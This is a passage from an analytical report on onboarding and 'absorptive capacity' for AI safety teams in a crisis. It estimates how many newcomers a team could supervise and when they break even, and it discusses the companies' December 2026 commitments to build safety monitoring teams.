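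Setting up tools is easier to automate. With one-command setup, a newcomer starts a script that installs the software, fetches the data and runs a small test with a known result. Automated setup probably accounts for part of the time that Microsoft's FirstMate tool saved new hires. Unlike a written guide, a script can run every night on a blank machine, so the team finds out within a day if it stops working.

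Granting permissions is slow when someone has to approve them one at a time. An organisation can instead attach permissions to roles, such as "visiting evaluator", and give each newcomer a role. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, surveyed more than 150 organisations and estimated that roles saved 0.55 hours of downtime per employee per year. That average includes everyone who stayed in the same job. If one employee in ten was new or had changed position, each of them gained about 5.5 hours.

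Setting up the roles took about 2.1 hours of staff time per employee, and the reduction in downtime alone would take nearly four years to save that much time. Most of the benefit came from easier checks on who had access to what. Setup took 18 months on average, which is too long if it begins after a crisis has started. A single team could probably go faster by using the roles already built into its software, as 78% of the organisations using roles did. But O'Connor and Loomis found that roles work poorly for some systems and jobs, possibly including research jobs that change every month.

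### Ready tasks and their order

A newcomer with working tools still needs something to do. If a team keeps a list of small, well-defined tasks, nobody has to invent one while the newcomer waits.

The best evidence for such lists comes from open-source software, where many projects label easy tasks "good first issues". Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, examined five large projects and three groups of GitHub projects, 1,155 in all. In one of those groups, the odds that a project accepted a newcomer's change were 5.6 times as high for labelled tasks as for others. At those odds, a project that accepted half of newcomers' other changes would accept about 85% of those for labelled tasks. In the second group the odds were twice as high, and in the third there was no clear difference. Bug fixes and changes that added fewer lines each had better odds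 in seven of the eight datasets.

These are correlations, and a project can accept a change that nobody badly needed. A safety team's list should therefore be mainly routine work that its experts would otherwise do themselves. Each task needs a way to tell when it is finished, preferably one that doesn't require an expert.

Ju and colleagues found that Microsoft's managers ordered newcomers' tasks in three ways. Twelve of the 15 started with simple tasks and made them gradually harder. One manager described giving newcomers simple bugs or configuration settings in the first week, small bugs and simple features for the next two or three weeks, and then three to nine months of work in one area before they designed a new feature. Another expected newcomers to design something after three or four months and to work independently after six.

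Two managers gave newcomers whatever task was at the top of the team's list. Teams under pressure often did this; four of six developers who had joined such teams started this way. One of the developers enjoyed learning on urgent work with highly focused colleagues. But eight of the 12 developers who started with top-priority tasks called them challenging, and one said she had no confidence at all. Both managers relied on experienced developers to work alongside the newcomer, which is the hardest kind of help for a late team to provide.

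The remaining approach was to assign the newcomer a loosely defined problem to explore. In the survey, 28% of managers used it for senior developers and 6% for juniors. Two of the six developers who began this way, one junior and one experienced, had not delivered anything when the researchers interviewed them.

The study covers one company, only 37 managers answered its survey, and Ju and colleagues didn't measure which order of tasks made people productive soonest. Still, it suggests that a late team that hasn't prepared is likely to give newcomers the most urgent work and then take experts off their own work to help them. A list, made in advance, of tasks that are both urgent and simple would avoid much of this, and one manager already looked for important tasks that newcomers could do.

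### Recorded decisions, mentors and practice runs

As Jones noted, much of what newcomers need to learn is the assumptions behind the team's work. A short dated note can record what the team decided, what alternatives it considered, why it rejected them and whom to ask. If an evaluation leaves out a certain kind of prompt because models had learned to recognise it, a newcomer who doesn't know this may spend a week putting it back. The case for such notes here rests mainly on this reasoning. The notes also stay accurate longer than instructions, because a record of why the team made a decision in March is still true in September, even if the team has since changed its mind.

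Mentors answer questions that aren't covered in any document. In the Microsoft interviews, 14 of the 18 people who had a mentor found the mentor helpful. Several managers thought mentors needed to communicate well, and the team's best researcher may not. A team can find out who teaches well by having several people, including recent recruits, mentor its ordinary new hires. This also gives the team a substitute if it relies on a single teacher who turns out to be essential elsewhere.

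In a practice run, a team brings in a few outsiders for several days and has them do real work on an older model. The outsiders learn the tools, and the team finds the broken instructions and missing permissions. The team can also record how many hours the outsiders took to get a first correct result and how many hours of expert help they needed. It would learn more about its own absorptive capacity from those figures than from any study of Microsoft. Some indirect support comes from the NHS, where returning staff who already had a link to a hospital worked about three times as many shifts as those without one. Cohen and Levinthal's point about practice suggests that one visit wouldn't be enough, especially if the crisis came a year later.

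### A playbook for days 1, 5 and 20

An onboarding playbook sets out the order of these measures in advance, so nobody has to plan a newcomer's first weeks during the emergency. The table gives a rough playbook for an AI safety team, adapted from the Microsoft managers' timetables, with times in working days.

| By the end of | The newcomer has | The team has prepared | An expert |
|---|---|---|---|
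| Day 1 | Installed the tools and reproduced a known evaluation result | A role with permissions, a setup command, a two-page summary of current work and a mentor | Explains the priorities to all the newcomers at once |
| Day 5 | Finished one small task and judged a set of transcripts with known faults | A task list and an answer key for the transcripts | Reviews the task |
| Day 20 | Taken over a recurring job, such as running the standard evaluations on each new version of a model | A written procedure, with rules for when to call an expert | Checks a sample of results and decides what the newcomer does next |

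The answer key shows whether a newcomer can spot misbehaviour without an expert rereading every transcript. Day 20 is an ambitious target, since even a strong engineer with AI tools may need up to three months before working steadily on well-defined tasks. A newcomer who isn't ready by day 20 could stay on smaller tasks or move to another job.

The playbook also needs to specify who can start a surge, what other work stops, and how many expert hours a week the newcomers may use. Without a limit on expert hours, a manager may keep adding people after the experts have run out of time. It would help to start with a small group and bring in the next only after the first has reached day 5. By then the first group will have found most of the mistakes in the instructions.

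### The US government's plans for a surge

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers similar preparations for the US government. It reports that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Issuing badges, computers and accounts normally takes a few more weeks.

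The report first proposes that agencies list the AI security experts on their staff, including their skills and clearances, since an agency might already employ someone it needs. Agencies would also arrange contracts before a crisis. Under a "zero-hour" contract, experts would get their clearances in advance, stay on call and bill only for the hours they work. Other contracts could include a clause allowing the agency to move contractors to crisis work.

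Members of the proposed reserve corps would keep their ordinary jobs and could serve the government for up to 130 days a year. They would also train with the agencies, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilian reserves are prone to confusion about who is in charge and who does what. Of these proposals, joint training does the most to raise absorptive capacity, while the inventories and contracts mainly help people arrive sooner.

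These plans draw on interviews and an analysis of hiring rules, so nobody yet knows how well they would work in a crisis. A reserve might also take people from the companies' safety teams. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects employers to resist lending experts during a crisis, when the employers need them most. If the emergency began at an AI company, that company would have good reason to keep its experts, because they know its systems.

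### Names and places

The number of people who volunteer doesn't show how many a team can use. In the NHS scheme, only about one in 12 of the nurses and midwives who volunteered in England got a job. A safety team could likewise collect 500 names and have work for only ten people.

Each newcomer needs a mentor with free hours, a suitable task, permissions, enough computing power and someone to review the results, and has to wait if any of these is missing. If a team has tasks and permissions for 20 people but its mentors and reviewers have time for only eight, its absorptive capacity is at most eight. A longer list of candidates would give the team more choice without raising that limit, and screening them would take up experts' time.

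It therefore makes sense to count the places first and then prepare somewhat more people than that, because some will be busy when needed. Preparing 12 people for eight places, with a practice run for each, would probably help more than keeping a register of hundreds.

### Costs and objections

Written guides go out of date unnoticed because a wrong sentence doesn't cause a crash. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) analysed more than 3,000 GitHub projects and found that 28.9% of the most popular ones contained at least one outdated reference to the code, and that 82.3% had contained one at some point. These references typically lasted for years. One outdated reference may do little harm. An outdated explanation may do more, but the paper's method can't detect it.

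An easy way to fix the instructions is to have each new recruit follow them and correct any mistakes. This task also suits beginners. In all three GitHub groups that Turzo and colleagues studied, projects were much more likely to accept newcomers' changes to documentation than their other changes.

Fast-moving research is harder to record than software. A team that changes its methods every few weeks may spend more time updating its notes than the notes save, and some of its judgement is tacit knowledge that nobody could write down anyway. Preparation for a surge is worthwhile only if

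chance of a surge × newcomers × expert hours saved on each × value of an hour in the crisis

is greater than the hours spent on preparation and upkeep, counting an expert's hour today as worth one. Suppose a team spends 80 hours preparing and five hours a month on upkeep for a year, or 140 hours in all. There is a 50% chance of a surge of ten newcomers, and preparation would save ten expert hours on each. If an hour in the crisis is worth three today, the expected saving is 150 hours, barely more than the cost. If it's worth the same as today, the saving is only 50. Six ordinary recruits during the year would save another 60 hours, so preparation that also helps with normal hiring is a much safer investment.

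Faster access also creates a security risk, because a spy or a careless recruit could get in faster too. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and orders agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. A surge of outsiders makes guarding the models harder. OpenAI cut standing privileges after the Hugging Face incident, and a role that is always active would bring some of them back. A company could instead check people in advance, keep their roles switched off until the surge, and limit them to reading certain transcripts or running approved evaluations. This leaves some delay, but it's better than designing the permissions during an emergency.

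AI assistants may make some preparation unnecessary. They can already explain code and set up tools, and researchers are developing more specialised help. *LACY* (2026) uses guided tours of code to simulate an expert mentor, and *Restructure This* (2026) uses AI to reorganise onboarding documents to overload newcomers less. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 45.9% of the developers who answered questions about documentation and teamwork wanted AI to help keep documents current, and 30.6% wanted it to speed up onboarding. They also wanted a person to approve every change, and one complained that AI was producing documents "that nobody will ever read or maintain".

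A team would therefore do better to record the reasons for its decisions than to spend weeks writing setup guides. An assistant could write the guides on the day, but it can't look up a reason that exists only in someone's head. It also can't decide how much access a newcomer should have, or free a senior researcher to review the newcomer's work.

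## How many newcomers an AI safety team could absorb

The number of newcomers a safety team can absorb depends on how many senior people it has, how much time they can spare, how quickly newcomers learn, and how long remains before the deadline. AI companies publish almost none of this, so the estimate below uses rough inputs. Anyone who knows a particular team can replace them with its real figures.

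### What the companies have disclosed

Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and cites reports of only two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat cautions that Olson didn't explain how she counted or define a safety role, which could include jobs as different as alignment research and policy.

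| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, March 2026 | About 170 with Google DeepMind | About 200 | About 170 with Anthropic |
| Growth in safety staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Senior share of safety staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Company-wide growth is a poor substitute for the missing figures because many of the new jobs are in sales. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and Mentat cites a March report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during the year. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

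The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). If newcomers need about a year before they can do central tasks, as suggested earlier, more than half of Anthropic's staff hadn't reached that point. This is weak evidence about the safety teams, because safety staff may have been there longer than sales staff.

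### The most people the seniors can supervise

Take a team of 50 people, a quarter of OpenAI's reported safety staff, and suppose 15 of them are senior enough to supervise others. Each can spare ten hours a week, and each newcomer needs five. These inputs are illustrative. The ceiling is

seniors × hours each can spare / hours each newcomer needs

which is 15 × 10 / 5, or 30 newcomers. Supervising them would take a quarter of the seniors' working time.

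The table varies the two kinds of hours. The hours a newcomer needs range from four a week, roughly what it takes to review a newcomer's code at Google, to 20, Cockburn's guess for a novice.

| Hours each senior can spare | Newcomer needs 4 | Newcomer needs 5 | Newcomer needs 10 | Newcomer needs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 37 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| 15 | 56 | 45 | 22 | 11 |

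The same team could supervise between three and 56 newcomers. A ceiling of 30 gives each senior two newcomers, which is within the range of 1.2 to 4.4 fellows per mentor that MATS has had. The number of seniors matters as much as their hours. With only eight seniors, the ceiling would fall to 16.

### What each newcomer adds

The ceiling is the number of people a team can supervise, even if they don't help before the deadline. Finding out whether they help requires adjusting the simple break-even condition given earlier, because newcomers keep using expert time after ramp-up and an expert's hour is worth more than an ordinary one.

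Suppose the deadline is D weeks away and ramp-up takes R weeks, during which the newcomer produces nothing. Afterwards the newcomer produces a share p of an established colleague's output. The newcomer uses h expert hours a week during ramp-up and k hours a week after it, and each expert hour is worth v ordinary ones. With a 40-hour week, the net gain in ordinary person-weeks is

p × (D − R) − v × (h × R + k × (D − R)) / 40

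as long as the deadline comes after ramp-up ends. Before then, the newcomer has only used up expert time.

In the illustrative case, a newcomer takes six weeks to ramp up and then produces half of normal output. The newcomer uses five hours of expert time a week during ramp-up and two afterwards, and expert time counts double. Ramp-up therefore uses 30 expert hours, or three-quarters of a week, which counts as 1.5 ordinary person-weeks. After that, the newcomer produces 0.5 of a person-week each week and uses expert time worth 0.1, for a net gain of 0.4. Making up the 1.5 at that rate takes 3.75 weeks, so the newcomer breaks even 9.75 weeks after starting.

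| Weeks until the deadline | Net person-weeks from one newcomer | From 30 newcomers | Change in the team's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.7 | −21 | −5% |
| 12 | +0.9 | +27 | +4.5% |
| 26 | +6.5 | +195 | +15% |

The percentages count a week of work by anyone on the original team as one unit. If the seniors' own weeks also count double, the team's normal output is larger and the changes shrink to −4%, +3.5% and +11.5%.

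With eight weeks left, this team cannot absorb any newcomers, even though its senior members could supervise 30 people. Adding any newcomers would cause a net loss, though adding fewer would make it smaller.

A manager could add a second group once the first has settled in. After six weeks, the original 30 newcomers need only 60 of the seniors' 150 spare hours, which leaves enough time to support another 18. If the deadline is 26 weeks from the start, those 18 have 20 weeks to work and add another 74 person-weeks. If it is 12 weeks from the start, they spend the rest of the project ramping up and reduce the team's output by 27 person-weeks, the same amount the first group added.

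### Which assumptions matter most

The next table gives a range for each input and where it comes from. Much of it is still judgement.

| Input | Illustrative value | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up time | 6 weeks | 4 to 13 weeks | The earlier guess of one to three months before steady work on well-defined tasks |
| Output afterwards | 50% of a colleague's | 25% to 100% | Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation used 50% for newcomers; the range is a guess |
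| Expert hours a week during ramp-up | 5 | 4 to 20 | Review times at Google and Cockburn's guess |
| Expert hours a week afterwards | 2 | 1 to 4 | Review times at Google, adjusted for how much the newcomer produces |
| Value of an expert's hour | 2 ordinary hours | 1 to 3 | A guess |

Changing one input at a time gives the following results, with the better end of each range first.

| Input changed | Break-even time in weeks | Net person-weeks after 12 weeks | Net person-weeks after 26 weeks |
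|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.75 | +0.9 | +6.5 |
| Ramp-up time | 6.5 or 21.1 | +2.2 or −3.0 | +7.8 or +2.0 |
| Output afterwards | 7.7 or 16.0 | +3.9 or −0.6 | +16.5 or +1.5 |
| Expert hours during ramp-up | 9.0 or 21.0 | +1.2 or −3.6 | +6.8 or +2.0 |
| Expert hours afterwards | 9.3 or 11.0 | +1.2 or +0.3 | +7.5 or +4.5 |
| Value of an expert's hour | 7.7 or 12.4 | +2.0 or −0.2 | +8.3 or +4.8 |

With 12 weeks left, ramp-up time matters most, closely followed by the expert hours newcomers use while ramping up. With 26 weeks left, what newcomers produce after ramping up matters far more than anything else. A team with three months left should therefore look for people who already know its tools, even if they are less talented. A team with six months has time for a stronger researcher to learn them.

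The break-even time is proportional to ramp-up time:

R × (1 + v × h / (40 × p − v × k))

With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, break-even comes at 1.625 times the ramp-up time R, so each week cut from ramp-up brings break-even forward by about 1.6 weeks.

The newcomer breaks even after 4.4 weeks if every input is at the better end of its range, but never breaks even if every input is at the worse end, because the expert time they use after ramp-up is worth more than their output. Both combinations are unlikely, but either is possible for a particular person on a particular team.

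In a few years, a junior recruit may produce less than half of a colleague's output. Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. A junior recruit's value would then depend on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities, which takes far longer than six weeks to learn.

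### The cost the estimate leaves out

The formula includes time spent on teaching and review but not on coordination. With the illustrative figures, 30 newcomers raise the team's output by 4.5% over 12 weeks. An extra 1.8 hours a week of meetings and messages for each of the original 50 people would cancel that gain. Over 26 weeks the gain is 15%, and it would take an extra six hours a week for each of them to cancel it.

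Both amounts are plausible. In the open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied, growing from 50 people to 80 went with 9% to 15% less output per person, before adjustment. A drop that large among the original staff would wipe out the 12-week gain and more than half of the 26-week gain, possibly nearly all of it. The real loss is likely to be smaller, because part of the drop probably comes from review, which the formula already includes, and from casual contributors, whom a company wouldn't have. Even so, a gain of 4.5% is too small to rely on.

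The formula also treats every newcomer alike. In practice, a manager gives the first few recruits the most suitable tasks and the best mentors, and the thirtieth gets what remains. This is a good reason to stop adding people well short of the ceiling.

### Compute, preparation, former staff and separate teams

Four changes to the illustrative case give very different results.

| Case | Ceiling | Break-even time in weeks | Net per newcomer after 8 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks |
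|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 30 | 9.75 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +6.5 |
| Compute for only ten newcomers | 30 | 12.4 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +3.2 |
| Prepared team | 42 | 4.3 | +1.5 | +3.1 | +8.7 |
| Returning former staff | 50 | 2.5 | +3.6 | +6.2 | +15.3 |
| Separate teams with their own leaders | 150 | 6.8 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +7.0 |

**Compute.** Suppose the team has enough computing power for ten newcomers to work normally, and the other 20 produce half as much as they otherwise would. Over 12 weeks, the first ten add nine person-weeks in total and the other 20 lose 12, so the manager should stop at ten. Over 26 weeks, all 30 are worth adding, though the last 20 contribute only 1.5 person-weeks each. The same calculation applies if access to an unreleased model is limited instead.

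The prepared team has halved ramp-up time to three weeks and, as in the earlier example, cut the expert time each newcomer needs to 3.5 hours a week. The team can therefore absorb more newcomers, and, more importantly, they can now be worth adding even when the deadline is eight weeks away. Nobody has shown that preparation can halve ramp-up time on a safety team, so this case is a target to test in practice runs.

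Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as they can now. A trial held before a crunch would also teach the candidates the team's tools. If the trial ran during a crunch, at five expert hours a week, it would take a full ordinary person-week of expert time per candidate, including those the team then turned down.

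For former staff, the figures assume two weeks of ramp-up, three hours a week of experts' time falling to two, and 75% of normal output afterwards. These are guesses, though the records of Microsoft's former interns and of NHS returners who already had a link to a hospital give some support for a fast return. Someone who left two years ago may find that most of the tools have changed.

The main difficulty is that there are few former staff and they might not come back. Some now work for a rival, such as Jan Leike, who went from OpenAI's Superalignment team to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Others left unhappy. Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, writing of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

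Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may add to the number of former employees who could return. Its employees held shares worth a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that many would leave. If three of the 15 seniors in the illustrative team left, its ceiling would drop from 30 to 24, but those three could return quickly in an emergency if the company stayed in touch with them.

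Engineers from elsewhere in the same company are easier to find than former staff. MATS distinguishes safety research from implementation, which means building tested methods into products without making the model worse at other things, such as coding or following instructions. Engineers who already know the company's systems can probably start on implementation nearly as fast as former staff, though they would still have to learn the research.

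**Separate teams.** The 30 newcomers form five groups of six. Each group has a leader from outside who supervises the other five and does no research herself. Those five still ramp up in six weeks and reach half of normal output, but each of the 30 people needs only one hour a week from the company's own experts. The ceiling of 150 has little practical relevance, because the company would need 25 such leaders, and the field lacks experienced research leaders more than anything else. This arrangement also works only for problems the company can hand over whole, such as repairing a known fault in thousands of evaluation scripts. But it should require much less coordination from the original team than having 30 people join its meetings.

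### A working estimate

For an unprepared team of 50 with 15 seniors, a reasonable guess is that it could absorb no ordinary newcomers with eight weeks left, five to ten with 12 weeks left, and 20 to 30 with 26 weeks left. The 12-week figure is far below the ceiling set by the seniors' time because the average gain is so small that only recruits with unusually suitable tasks would be worth adding. At 26 weeks, the seniors' time becomes the main limit.

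A few former staff or internal engineers could help at any of these deadlines, but they would use some of the same senior staff hours as other newcomers. If OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff had the same share of seniors and worked in four teams of this kind, the company could absorb about 120 people, four times as many as one team. If only a tenth of those 200 were senior enough to supervise, the ceiling would be 40.

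### How fast AI companies have grown

Adding 30 people to a team of 50 increases its size by 60%. AI companies have grown faster than that, though over longer periods. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic went from 85 people to 300 in a single year, apparently 2023. In the same year, OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770, and Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, grew from 150 in January to 275.

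At a steady growth rate, Anthropic would have taken about 19 weeks to grow by 60% that year, so adding 30 people at once to a team of 50 is more abrupt than one of the fastest expansions in the industry. By the end of the year, at most 85 of Anthropic's 300 people, or 28%, had been there since January. That is close to the 30% of seniors in the illustrative team, although long-serving staff aren't necessarily senior.

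These companies kept releasing models while they grew, so rapid hiring didn't stop their work. Nobody knows how much it slowed them in the first few months. A company that expects to exist for years can also accept a slow quarter that a project with a deadline can't. The new staff also included salespeople and others who needed little of the researchers' time.

The safety field normally grows much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* measured growth of 21% a year, and at that rate a team of 50 would add about two people in 12 weeks, so its managers would have no experience of taking on ten people that quickly, let alone 30.

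MATS is the closest example of a safety organisation that expanded quickly. Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, its number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while its number of mentors increased about fourteenfold. So it grew mainly by finding more mentors, most of whom already worked elsewhere in the field. An AI company can't recruit mentors that way in a crisis, because it needs people who know its own systems.

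### Six companies with the same deadline

In December 2026, six companies took on a deadline too short for ordinary hiring. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor, by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

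The dates implement a September accord that set no deadlines. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The companies had four weeks to form their teams. On the illustrative figures, even a recruit who started on the day of the announcement would still be ramping up on 31 December, and by 31 January would have taken up about half a person-week more of the team's time than they had contributed. The companies will therefore have to rely mostly on people they already employ. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this may mean little more than reassigning an existing group.

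Absorbing newcomers is harder for a company with hardly any safety staff. Duball's list of the September signatories has xAI where the December list has SpaceX, and xAI reportedly had two or three safety people. If three people each spent ten hours a week supervising, they could take on about six newcomers. To build a team faster, SpaceX would have to move engineers from other work or hire experienced people from other companies.

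All six companies are likely to want the same few hundred experienced people. Someone who leaves one company's safety team for another becomes a newcomer again, and on the illustrative figures her old team can supervise two fewer people. So for some months the field can supervise fewer newcomers. Contracts also slow these moves. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months, which would keep a researcher who resigned in December from joining a rival until at least June.

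Competition may be worst for security specialists. The controls are partly meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is largely security work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. The paper also found very few programmes that train people for this work.

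The auditors need experienced people too. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Six audits of that size would take about 160 person-weeks, or 15 people working full time for 11 weeks, and an audit of model safety could easily be larger than METR's study of research speed. The auditors would also be new to each company's systems and would need its experts to explain them while those experts were setting up the new internal teams. Since the accord doesn't say when the audits must end, a company could sign the contract in December and have the auditors start in February, when its own staff might have more time for them.
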